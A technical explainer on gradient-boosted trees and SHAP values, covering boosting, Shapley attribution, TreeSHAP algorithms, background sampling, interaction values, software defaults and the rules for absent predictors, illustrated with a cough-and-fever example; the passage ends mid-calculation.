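# Gradient-boosted trees with SHAP values: how predictor rankings are made and when they can be trusted

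## Boosted trees, Shapley values and predictor rankings

Gradient-boosted trees are prediction models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier trees. SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction among the model's input variables, called predictors in statistics and features in machine learning. Each predictor's share can be positive or negative. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often use the trees to predict an outcome from a table of patients or survey respondents, then use SHAP values to report which predictors matter most.

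A researcher usually fits the model, computes a SHAP value for every predictor in every row, and publishes a bar chart in which each bar's length is the average size of one predictor's SHAP values. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, did this with a United States health survey from the early 1970s. They used 79 predictors to model the risk of death among 14,407 people over twenty years of follow-up, and drew the bar chart next to a plot of the individual SHAP values.

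Such a chart ranks the predictors. How to interpret the ranking depends on how the trees came to use some predictors more than others, on the rule that divides the credit among them, and on whether the reader wants to learn about the model, the data or the world.

### From one tree to a sum of trees

A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as whether a patient's systolic blood pressure exceeds 140. Each row's answers lead to an end point, or leaf, and all rows in the same leaf get the same predicted number. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001), the paper that set out gradient boosting, describes a tree as a set of non-overlapping regions that together cover every combination of predictor values, with one constant per region. Under squared error, the constant is the mean outcome of the training rows in that region. A split depends only on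 whether a predictor's value lies above or below a threshold, so a few extreme laboratory results have little effect.

One small tree predicts crudely. For a numerical outcome and squared error, boosting improves on it as follows:

1. Take the mean outcome as the prediction for every row.
2. Subtract the current prediction from the outcome in each row. The differences are the residuals.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals.
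4. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add it to the current prediction.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of trees or when the error on held-out rows no longer falls.

In symbols, with $h_m$ for the tree at step $m$ and $\nu$ for the learning rate,

$$F_0(x)=\bar{y}, \qquad F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x).$$

The algorithm never goes back to revise an earlier tree.

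Clinical studies predict risks more often than quantities, and the same loop works for both if the loss is changed. For an outcome coded 1 or 0, each tree fits the difference between the outcome and the currently predicted probability. The trees add up to a log-odds, which a logistic function turns into a probability. SHAP values for such a model usually divide the log-odds among the predictors. The mortality model used the loss of a Cox survival regression, so its trees add up to a log hazard ratio.

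The choice of splits decides which predictors get into the model. No program can try every possible tree, so the algorithm is greedy: it begins with a single leaf, compares candidate thresholds on all available predictors, keeps the split that reduces the loss most, and repeats this in each branch. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, score a split into a left and a right group by

$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\bigl[Q_{\text{left}}+Q_{\text{right}}-Q_{\text{unsplit}}\bigr]-\gamma, \qquad\text{where } Q=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}\text{ for each group of rows.}$$

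Here $G$ is the sum of the loss's first derivatives over the rows in a group, and $H$ is the sum of its second derivatives. The unsplit group combines the left and right groups. With squared error, $G$ is minus the sum of the residuals and $H$ is the number of rows, so the score favours splits that separate rows with high residuals from rows with low ones. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls leaf values towards zero, and $\gamma$ sets a minimum gain. Chen and Guestrin's algorithm also learns from the data which branch of each split should take rows with a missing value by default. Each split uses only the highest-scoring predictor, even when another scores almost as high.

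A small example from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the loop. A score for some illness is 90 for patients with cough and fever, 10 for patients with cough alone, and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The mean is 25, so the first residuals are 65, −15, −25 and −25. Suppose each tree may make one split, there are no penalties, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first tree splits on cough, because the residuals average 25 with cough and −25 without it, against 20 and −20 for fever. The predictions move to 27.5 with cough and 22.5 without it. The second tree also splits on cough (22.5 against 20), as does the third (20.25 against 20), and only the fourth splits on fever.

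A model built from one-split trees can only add a cough effect to a fever effect, no matter how many trees it has. Its predictions settle near 70 for patients with both symptoms, whose true score is 90, and near −20 for patients with neither. Trees with two levels of splits do reach 90, because the second split can depend on the result of the first.

### What the settings do

Friedman's rule is that a tree with $J$ leaves can express interactions among at most $J-1$ predictors, and that adding more trees of that size does not raise the limit. Choosing the depth or number of leaves therefore limits which interactions the model can contain. In his simulations with 100 randomly generated target functions, error exceeded that of the best tree size by an average of 23.2% for trees with two leaves, 2.4% for trees with six leaves, and 3.7% for trees with 21 leaves.

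A lower learning rate requires more trees. In another of Friedman's simulations, a rate of 1, meaning no shrinkage, fit best after 15 trees, when its average error was 48% of a constant prediction's. A rate of 0.125 took 146 trees and cut the error to 32% of that baseline. A rate of 0.03 took 855 trees and did not reduce the error further. Friedman could not explain why shrinking each step helps so much.

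Row subsampling fits each tree to a random part of the training rows. Friedman (2002), in *Stochastic gradient boosting*, found that with 500 rows the best fraction was about 40%, which typically cut the absolute error by 11% compared with using all rows. With 5,000 rows the best fraction was closer to 60% and the typical reduction was about 5%. He tentatively suggests that trees from different subsamples make less correlated errors, which partly cancel when the trees are summed. Column subsampling restricts each tree, level or split to a random subset of the predictors. Chen and Guestrin report that, according to user feedback, this prevents overfitting even better than row subsampling.

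The random seed determines which rows and columns the program draws. Different seeds lead to different trees when sampling is on, but the seed has little effect if every tree uses all rows and columns. The XGBoost documentation and LightGBM's *Parameters* page both list sampling as off by default. A researcher who changes only the seed under default settings may well get the same ranking again, which is no evidence that the ranking would hold in a new sample of patients.

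Published models can sit far from the defaults, as the mortality model does:

| Setting | XGBoost default | LightGBM default | Mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Tree size | depth up to 6 | up to 31 leaves | depth up to 4 |
| Number of trees | user's choice | 100 | 6,765 |
| Rows per tree | all | all | 50% |
| Columns per tree | all | all | all |

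Three programs for boosting trees are widely used, and all of them produce a sum of trees. In 2015, XGBoost was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog. LightGBM is designed for speed, and Ke and colleagues (2017) report in *LightGBM* that it trained more than 20 times faster than conventional boosting in the best case, with almost the same accuracy. CatBoost, from the company Yandex, has its own method for handling categorical predictors. It also uses random permutations of the rows to stop information about the outcome from leaking into training, a scheme that Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) call ordered boosting in *CatBoost*.

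### How Shapley values divide a prediction

A sum of 6,765 trees is too large to read, so researchers use SHAP values to attribute each prediction to the predictors. These values are based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the predictors, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

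A coalition is a set of predictors whose values count as known while the others count as absent. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected prediction when only the predictors in coalition $S$ are known. With no predictor known, $v$ is the average prediction; with all of them known, it is the prediction for the patient at hand. For a model with $M$ predictors that form the set $N$, the Shapley value of predictor $i$ is

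$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when predictor $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ when the patient's values are revealed one at a time in random order. The predictors in $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, the remaining ones can come after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders, and there are $M!$ orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that predictor $i$ makes to the expected prediction over all possible orders.

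In the cough-and-fever example there are only two orders. Take a tree that reproduces the four scores exactly, and a patient with both symptoms:

- Nothing known: the expected score is 25.
- Only cough known: the score is 90 or 10 with equal chances, so the expected score is 50.
- Only fever known: the score is 90 or 0, so the expected score is 45.
- Both known: the score is 90.

If cough comes first, it adds 25 and fever adds the remaining 40. If fever comes first, it adds 20 and cough adds 45. The averages are 35 for cough and 30 for fever, and they sum to 65, the distance from 25 to 90. The same arithmetic for the other patients gives:

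| Symptoms | Predicted score | SHAP value of cough | SHAP value of fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 90 | +35 | +30 |
| Cough only | 10 | +15 | −30 |
| Fever only | 0 | −35 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −15 | −10 |

A symptom the patient lacks also receives a value, because the model uses its absence to make the prediction. The last two patients have the same predicted score but quite different attributions. When a patient has fever but no cough, fever by itself raises the expected score, and the missing cough then lowers it by more than fever raised it.

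With 79 predictors there are about $6\times10^{23}$ coalitions, far too many to list. TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms for tree models, computes the exact Shapley values without listing each coalition.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justified using Shapley values by three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions for a prediction, added to the average prediction, to equal that prediction. Missingness requires a predictor that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a predictor's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other predictors are present, its attribution does not fall. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per predictor, only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous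 proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) later gave a full proof.

The Saabas method, an older heuristic, can violate consistency. Lundberg and colleagues showed this by comparing the example with a simpler tree that gives 80 for cough and fever together and 0 otherwise. In the simpler tree, each symptom has a SHAP value of 30 for a patient with both. Adding 10 points for every patient with a cough produces the scores above and raises the SHAP value of cough to 35. The Saabas method follows only the order of the tree's splits. The simpler tree splits on fever first, which leaves 40 points for cough. The other tree splits on cough first, so cough's credit drops to 25 even though cough has become more important.

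All three properties describe how the attributions relate to a given model and a given $v$, so attributions can satisfy them even when the model is poor. The properties also do not specify how to compute $v$, since a tree cannot make a prediction until something stands in for the absent predictors. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that, partly for this reason, several Shapley values are in use despite the uniqueness theorem. In the example, the choice of $v$ makes no difference because cough and fever are independent. In most clinical and social data, the predictors are correlated, and the choice can change the order of the bars.

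### Three readings of a ranking

Even when SHAP values are calculated correctly, a reader can take a bar chart of them as a description of the fitted model, of the predictive information in the data, or of causes in the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguished the first two in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argued that the right kind of SHAP value depends on which one the researcher cares about.

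A ranking of the fitted model shows which predictors affect its output. A rejected loan applicant needs this kind of ranking because the bank's model made the decision. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's predictors by SHAP value, and set them to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings from marginal SHAP values, which ignore correlations when filling in absent predictors, than with rankings from conditional SHAP values, which take correlations into account. Conditional values can assign credit to a predictor that the model does not use, and changing such a predictor does not change the output.

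Most published rankings are meant to show which measurements carry information about the outcome. An epidemiologist, for example, rarely cares about one set of trees for its own sake. Suppose the data in the example contained both a thermometer reading and the patient's report of fever. The trees might use only the thermometer reading. A ranking of the model would then put the patient's report at the bottom, even though the report may predict the illness almost as well as the reading.

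Chen and colleagues tested this kind of case with gene-expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking than marginal ones did. Marginal values also did better when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated predictors. The kind of model can therefore matter as much as the kind of SHAP value. Boosted trees choose one predictor at each split, so they may behave differently from both of these regressions.

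The experiment doesn't show that rankings from real patients' data can be read causally. The 40 genes did cause the simulated response, but every cause was among the measured predictors, and the rest of the response was noise. Real patients have unmeasured causes, and many of their measurements are consequences of the disease or stand in for something that nobody recorded. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists conflicts with intuitive causal relevance and sensitivity to correlated predictors among the known limitations of Shapley attributions.

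In the cough-and-fever tree, a drug that brings down the temperature of a patient with both symptoms would lower the predicted score from 90 to 10, but if an infection causes the fever, the patient would still have the infection.

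## How TreeSHAP computes the values exactly

The Shapley formula uses the expected prediction for every coalition, and a model with $M$ predictors has $2^M$ coalitions. Computing these expectations one at a time requires going through the leaves of every tree once per coalition. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each, the number of leaf visits grows in proportion to $TL2^M$. The mortality model has 79 predictors and 6,765 trees with up to 16 leaves each, so explaining one person's prediction this way would take about $6.5\times10^{28}$ leaf visits.

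Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for models in general, so no known algorithm is fast for all of them. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling coalitions, but precise estimates take a long time. For their data on 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease and 333 predictors, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that low-variance sampling estimates would take almost two days of processor time. Interaction values, which credit pairs of predictors, would take more than three years.

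Trees are easier because the Shapley values for a sum of functions are the sums of the values for each function. A boosted model is a sum of trees, and each tree is a sum over its leaves, since a leaf contributes its own value if the row ends there and zero otherwise. A program can therefore compute the credit from one leaf at a time and add the results. A leaf four splits deep involves at most four predictors, so the other 75 in the mortality model get no credit from it. As Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, conditional SHAP values do not allow this shortcut, because they can credit a predictor that the tree never uses.

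TreeSHAP has one algorithm for path-dependent SHAP values, which average over a tree's branches, weighting each by the share of training rows that went down it. It has another for marginal SHAP values, which take the values of absent predictors from background data. Both give the same result for the cough-and-fever tree, where the symptoms are independent.

### The path-dependent algorithm

For a single coalition, the calculation starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. If a split uses a predictor in the coalition, all the weight goes down the branch that matches the patient's value. If the predictor is not in the coalition, the weight divides between the two branches in proportion to the number of training rows that went down each. The expected prediction is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the weight that reaches it.

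The cough-and-fever tree splits on cough and then on fever. If the only known input is that the patient has a fever, half the weight goes down each cough branch. The half on the cough side reaches the leaf with a score of 90 and the other half reaches a score of 0, so the expected score is 45.

Lundberg and colleagues avoid repeating this for each coalition by sending all the coalitions down the tree together. They can do so because the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each predictor on the path. For predictor $j$, let $t_j$ be 1 if the patient's value passes the leaf's conditions on $j$, and 0 if it fails any of them. Let $s_j$ be the share of training rows that took the required branch, multiplied over the splits if the path uses $j$ more than once. A leaf with value $u$ then adds to the expected prediction for coalition $S$ the amount

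$$u\prod_{j\in S}t_j\prod_{j\notin S}s_j,$$

where $j$ runs over the predictors on the path. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends on its size, so a single running total would mix coalitions that need different weights. The algorithm instead carries a short list down the tree, with one entry for each coalition size. Two operations maintain it:

- EXTEND adds a predictor to the list when the path reaches a split on it. Coalitions that include the predictor move up one size and take the factor $t_j$. Coalitions that leave it out keep their size and take the factor $s_j$.
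- UNWIND takes a predictor out again and restores the list to what it would have been without it. The algorithm uses it when a path splits on the same predictor a second time, before extending the list with the updated factors. It also unwinds each predictor in turn at the leaf.

After the algorithm unwinds predictor $i$ at a leaf, the list describes the coalitions of the other predictors on the path. If its entries sum to $W_i$, the leaf gives predictor $i$ a credit of

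$$u\,(t_i-s_i)\,W_i .$$

The patient with both symptoms reaches the leaf with a score of 90, so $t_j$ is 1 for both symptoms. Half the training rows take each branch, so $s_j$ is ½ for both. Unwinding cough leaves only fever in the list. The entry for fever unknown is ½ × ½ = 0.25, where the first ½ is the Shapley weight, and the entry for fever known is ½ × 1 = 0.5. They sum to 0.75, so cough gets 90 × (1 − ½) × 0.75 = 33.75 from this leaf, and fever gets the same amount.

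The leaf with a score of 10 requires a cough and no fever, so $t_j$ is zero for fever. Cough gets 10 × ½ × 0.25 = 1.25 and fever gets 10 × (0 − ½) × 0.75 = −3.75. The remaining leaves have a score of 0 and add nothing. The totals are 35 for cough and 30 for fever, as in the calculation over the two orders.

The list has about as many entries as the path has predictors. With a maximum depth of $D$, unwinding one predictor takes on the order of $D$ steps, and each leaf has up to $D$ predictors to unwind. The total running time is therefore $O(TLD^2)$ instead of $O(TL2^M)$. For the mortality model, $TLD^2$ is about 1.7 million. Lundberg and colleagues report that an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 predictors takes 0.08 seconds to explain. The algorithm needs no data beyond the row counts stored in the trees, and its results contain no sampling noise.

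### The marginal algorithm

Marginal SHAP values for a row $x$ are easiest to compute against a single background row $z$. For each coalition of predictors, the model makes a prediction for a hybrid row, in which the coalition's predictors have their values from $x$ and the others have their values from $z$. The SHAP values of all the predictors add up to the prediction for $x$ minus the prediction for $z$.

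Whether a hybrid row can reach a given leaf depends on which splits on its path $x$ and $z$ pass. If both pass a split, that split makes no difference. If neither passes it, no hybrid can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing to the SHAP values. The same is true if the path splits twice on one predictor and only $x$ passes one of those splits while only $z$ passes the other.

In the remaining cases, let $a$ be the number of predictors on the path whose conditions only $x$ satisfies, and $b$ the number whose conditions only $z$ satisfies. A hybrid row reaches the leaf only if all of the $a$ predictors are known and all of the $b$ predictors are absent. For a leaf with value $u$, the credits are

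$$u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each of the } a \text{ predictors},\qquad -u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each of the } b \text{ predictors}.$$

The fractions are again probabilities over random orders. A predictor among the $a$ brings the hybrid row to the leaf if it comes after the rest of the $a$ and before all of the $b$. A predictor among the $b$ takes the row away from the leaf if it comes after all of the $a$ and before the rest of the $b$. The formula replaces a sum over $2^{a+b}$ coalitions with a number that a program can look up. The original description of the algorithm did not prove that it was correct, but Laberge and Pequignot (2022) later gave a proof in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

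Suppose $x$ is the patient with both symptoms and $z$ is a patient with neither. At the leaf with a score of 90, only $x$ satisfies the conditions on cough and fever, so $a=2$ and $b=0$, and each symptom gets 90 × ½ = 45. At the leaf with a score of 10, only $x$ satisfies the condition on cough and only $z$ satisfies the condition that fever is absent, so $a=b=1$, and cough gets 5 and fever gets −5. The totals are 50 for cough and 40 for fever, which sum to the 90-point difference between the two patients' scores.

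With more than one background row, the SHAP value is the average of the single-row values. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the background here consists of four equally weighted rows:

| Background row $z$ | Score of $z$ | Cough | Fever | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Cough only | 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Fever only | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Both symptoms | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
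| Average | 25 | 35 | 30 | 65 |

A symptom gets no credit when the background patient also has it. The 35 points for cough are therefore an average over comparisons in which cough received 90, 50 or 0 points.

The program can handle each pair of rows, $x$ and $z$, without visiting every leaf. When both rows take the same branch, it follows only that branch. The first time they diverge on a predictor along a path, it explores both branches and records which row each one belongs to. If they diverge on that predictor again further down, it takes the branch of the row already recorded. The running time for one pair is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the model, and the total running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows.

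### How large the background sample should be

The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. A random sample only estimates the average over all the rows it was drawn from. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error of this estimate is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows, so using ten times as many rows reduces the typical error to about a third.

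Whether 100 background rows are enough depends on how close the SHAP values are. For the patient with both symptoms, cough's SHAP value is 5 points higher than fever's, but the difference computed against a single background row ranges from −80 to 90, with a standard deviation of about 60. With 100 randomly drawn rows, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so fever would rank above cough in about one sample in five. With 1,000 rows, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the order reverses in fewer than one sample in 200. A score that jumps by 80 points at one split is an extreme case, but close values are common in rankings with dozens of predictors.

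Explaining more patients does not necessarily reduce the error from the background sample. All the explanations use the same sample, so their errors are correlated and may not cancel when averaged over patients.

The shap library also sometimes reduces the background data to a smaller sample automatically. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 (May 2026) logs a message when this happens. A researcher who supplies 5,000 background rows should check that the library used all of them.

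Path-dependent values avoid this sampling error because the row counts in the trees come from the whole training set. But they do not converge to the marginal values as the training set grows, so they are not a more precise estimate of those values.

### SHAP interaction values

A patient with both symptoms scores 90 mainly because the two occur together, yet ordinary SHAP values assign all the credit to single symptoms. SHAP interaction values separate the part that belongs to pairs. For predictors $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

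$$\Phi_{i,j}=\frac12\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-2-|S|)!}{(M-1)!}\,\Delta_{i,j}(S),$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions $S$ that contain neither $i$ nor $j$, and

$$\Delta_{i,j}(S)=\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The difference $\Delta_{i,j}(S)$ measures how much more predictor $i$ changes the expected prediction when $j$ is known than when $j$ is absent. The factor ½ splits the effect equally, so that $\Phi_{i,j}=\Phi_{j,i}$. The main effect of a predictor is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its share of every interaction:

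$$\Phi_{i,i}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{i,j}.$$

With two predictors, the only coalition in the sum is the empty one. For the patient with both symptoms, the difference is (90 − 45) − (50 − 25) = 20, so cough and fever each get 10 points for the interaction. The main effects are 35 − 10 = 25 for cough and 30 − 10 = 20 for fever. The two main effects and the two interaction shares sum to 65.

The same calculation for the other patients gives:

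| Symptoms | Main effect of cough | Main effect of fever | Interaction, to each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | +25 | +20 | +10 |
| Cough only | +25 | −20 | −10 |
| Fever only | −25 | +20 | −10 |
| Neither | −25 | −20 | +10 |

In this example, each symptom's main effect depends only on whether the patient has that symptom. The rest of the variation in the SHAP values comes from the interaction, which raises both values when the patient has both symptoms or neither, and lowers both when the patient has only one.

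TreeSHAP can compute interaction values from ordinary SHAP values. For each predictor $j$, it runs once with $j$ fixed as known and once with $j$ fixed as absent. Half the difference in the SHAP value of predictor $i$ is $\Phi_{i,j}$. Repeating this for every predictor increases the running time to $O(TMLD^2)$. The output also grows to one $M\times M$ matrix per patient, or about 90 million numbers for the 14,407 people and 79 predictors in the mortality data.

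Laberge and Pequignot adapted the marginal algorithm to another way of dividing the credit, the Shapley-Taylor index. A predictor's main effect is then the change it makes when it is the first to become known. This gives the same 25, 20 and 10 in the cough-and-fever example. The two methods can give different values when three or more predictors interact, so a paper that reports interactions should name the index it used.

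### Faster algorithms

The original path-dependent algorithm is already fast for small models, and later work has mainly helped with large models, deep trees and large background samples. In *GPUTreeShap*, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) moved the calculation to graphics processors, which can handle many paths at once. Other researchers reduced the number of steps, but some of their methods need a preparatory stage that grows exponentially with tree depth, and one method, Linear TreeSHAP, suffers from rounding errors.

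A newer group of algorithms replaces the list of coalition sizes with an integral. Suppose each predictor joins the coalition independently with probability $p$. Averaging over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives every coalition exactly its Shapley weight, because

$$\int_0^1 p^{|S|}(1-p)^{M-|S|-1}\,dp=\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}.$$

With the factors $t_j$ and $s_j$ from the path-dependent algorithm, the credit from one leaf becomes

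$$u\,(t_i-s_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-p)\,s_j+p\,t_j\bigr]\,dp .$$

For cough and the leaf with a score of 90, the product has a single factor, ½ + ½$p$. Its integral is 0.75, the same number that remained after unwinding cough.

The integrand is a polynomial, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical integration method, can integrate it exactly by evaluating it at a few fixed points. A path with $d$ different predictors needs $d/2$ points, rounded up. Li, Yu and Low (2026) introduced this approach to tree explanations in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, extended it to interactions and found that eight points were enough in practice, even for very deep trees. More points did not improve accuracy because the remaining error was already as small as single-precision rounding error. With the number of points fixed, the computation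 per prediction is proportional to the number of nodes in the model.

Wettenstein and colleagues compared their program with the TreeSHAP code then in XGBoost, using 12 models trained on four datasets. On an ordinary processor, theirs was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast for SHAP values, with a median of 3.84. For pairwise interactions, the median was 12.86 and the maximum was 58.11, although two models could not be compared because the older code ran out of time. The time saved on a small model is hardly noticeable. With ten trees of maximum depth 6, explaining 1,000 rows took 2 milliseconds instead of 4. With 10,000 trees of depth 16, it took under 6 seconds instead of 52.

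The gain in numerical stability also depends on tree depth. In the hardest of the 12 cases, the SHAP values from the older code stopped adding up correctly in trees more than 32 levels deep, while the quadrature values stayed accurate. Trees grown with the default settings of XGBoost or LightGBM never get that deep, so rounding errors of this kind are unlikely to explain a strange ranking in an older paper.

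*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the integral to models whose prediction for a coalition is a product with one factor per predictor, or a weighted sum of such products. These include trees, Cox regressions and, on the odds scale, logistic regression. The method also computes marginal SHAP values with background data. The user sets a limit on the error for any predictor, and the program calculates in advance how many points will guarantee that the error stays within it. Setting the limit to zero gives the exact values with half as many points as predictors, rounded up.

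On a survival problem with 396,065 predictors, QuadraSHAP took about five minutes on a graphics processor to compute one exact explanation, but only 0.36 seconds with an error tolerance of one millionth. A tolerance saves less time for boosted trees, because a path with six predictors needs only three quadrature points for an exact answer. The guarantee that the error stays within the tolerance also doesn't cover rounding or the error from a finite background sample. In the cough-and-fever example, the sampling error could still be several points even if the numerical error were below one millionth.

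For marginal values, a program that compares every pair of rows makes 14.4 million comparisons to explain the 14,407 people in the mortality data against 1,000 background rows. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2026) made the work grow with the sum of the two row counts instead of their product. Their algorithm, WOODELF, records which splits on a leaf's path each row passes. A path with three splits has only eight possible patterns, so the program can count the background rows with each pattern and work with patterns instead of pairs of rows.

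Nadel and Wettenstein computed SHAP values for 3 million rows against 5 million background rows, with 127 predictors, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. At such speeds a researcher can use the entire training set as background data instead of a small sample.

WOODELF needs much more computation for deep trees. The complexity formula in *Woodelf++* (2026) contains the term $3^D$, where $D is the tree depth. This term is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16. A follow-up, *WOODELF-HD* (2026), adapts the method to deep trees.

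CatBoost models allow another shortcut because each tree uses the same split at every node of a given level. A tree of depth 6 therefore involves at most six predictors. Filom and colleagues derived a formula that gives the marginal values for each leaf from the leaf weights stored in the model. The program computes a table for each tree once, then finds the values for a new patient by looking up one leaf per tree. The leaf weights come from the whole training set, so this method also needs no background sample.

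### Default settings in current software

In the shap library, the choice between the two algorithms depends by default on whether the user supplies background data. The relevant setting of `TreeExplainer`, `feature_perturbation`, has had the default value `"auto"` since version 0.47, of March 2025. XGBoost and the newer library shapiq have defaults of their own:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| shap: `TreeExplainer(model)` | path-dependent SHAP values |
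| shap: `TreeExplainer(model, data)` | marginal SHAP values, with `data` as background |
| XGBoost: `predict(..., pred_contribs=True)` | path-dependent SHAP values |
| XGBoost: `predict(..., pred_interactions=True)` | path-dependent interaction values |
| shapiq: `TreeExplainer(model)` | path-dependent SHAP values |

Two researchers can run shap on the same model and get different kinds of SHAP values if only one of them passes a background dataset. Readers cannot tell which kind a paper used if its methods section mentions only "TreeSHAP".

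The XGBoost developers replaced their earlier TreeSHAP code with Quadrature-TreeSHAP in XGBoost 3.3.0 (June 2026). The change also affects many users of shap, because shap calls XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models. The new method computes the same quantity, so upgrading should change the results only by rounding error, except in very deep trees.

For a yes-or-no outcome in XGBoost, shap breaks down the predicted log-odds by default. Users can choose the predicted probability or the model's loss instead, but only with the marginal algorithm, which requires background data. By default, shap also checks that the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's output. Its `approximate=True` option is faster but replaces the Shapley calculation with the Saabas method, which gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

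## What it means for a predictor to be absent

Marginal, conditional and path-dependent SHAP values differ only in how they treat the predictors outside a coalition. This choice made no difference in the examples so far because cough and fever were independent. But symptoms of the same illness usually occur together, and the three methods can then give quite different values for the same prediction.

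### Three rules

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the patient whose prediction we want to explain, and $X$ a person drawn at random from the population. The subscripts $S$ and $\bar S$ denote the known and absent predictors.

The marginal rule gives the known predictors the patient's values and takes the absent ones from a random person:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

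All the absent values come from the same random person, so they keep their correlations with one another. The rule breaks only their correlation with the known values. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) puts the corresponding question in clinical terms. If we replace some of the values of a random patient from the cohort with those of the patient at hand, how much does the predicted risk change, on average, when we replace one more?

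The conditional rule averages the predictions for people who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The comparison here is between the average prediction in a cohort of people who share some of the patient's characteristics and the average among people who share those characteristics and one more.

At each split in a tree, the path-dependent rule sends all the weight down the patient's branch if the predictor is known, and divides it between the branches in proportion to their shares of the training rows if the predictor is absent. It is hard to state a clinical question that this rule answers. Sundararajan and Najmi report in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that when they asked Lundberg which distribution of the predictors the rule assumes, he replied that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

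### One patient under the three rules

The scores are the same as in the earlier example: 90 for cough and fever together, 10 for cough alone, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 40% of people have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a cough, and 10% have only a fever. The average score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 37, so a patient with both symptoms scores 53 points above average.

If only the cough is known, the marginal rule fills in fever at its overall frequency of 50%, so the expected score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50. The conditional rule uses the frequency of fever among people with a cough, which is 80%, so the expected score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. If only the fever is known, the expected score is 45 under the marginal rule and 72 under the conditional rule.

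The path-dependent result depends on which symptom the tree splits on first. When the tree splits on cough first, if only the cough is known, all the weight goes down the cough branch, where 80% of the training rows have a fever, so the expected score is 74. If only the fever is known, half the weight goes down each branch of the cough split, and the expected score is 45.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, cough split first | Path-dependent, fever split first |
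|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Only cough known | 50 | 74 | 74 | 50 |
| Only fever known | 45 | 72 | 45 | 72 |
| Both known | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **SHAP value of cough** | **29** | **27.5** | **41** | **15.5** |
| **SHAP value of fever** | **24** | **25.5** | **12** | **37.5** |

Each SHAP value is again an average over two orders. For cough, the calculations are:

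- Marginal: [(50 − 37) + (90 − 45)] / 2 = 29
- Conditional: [(74 − 37) + (90 − 72)] / 2 = 27.5
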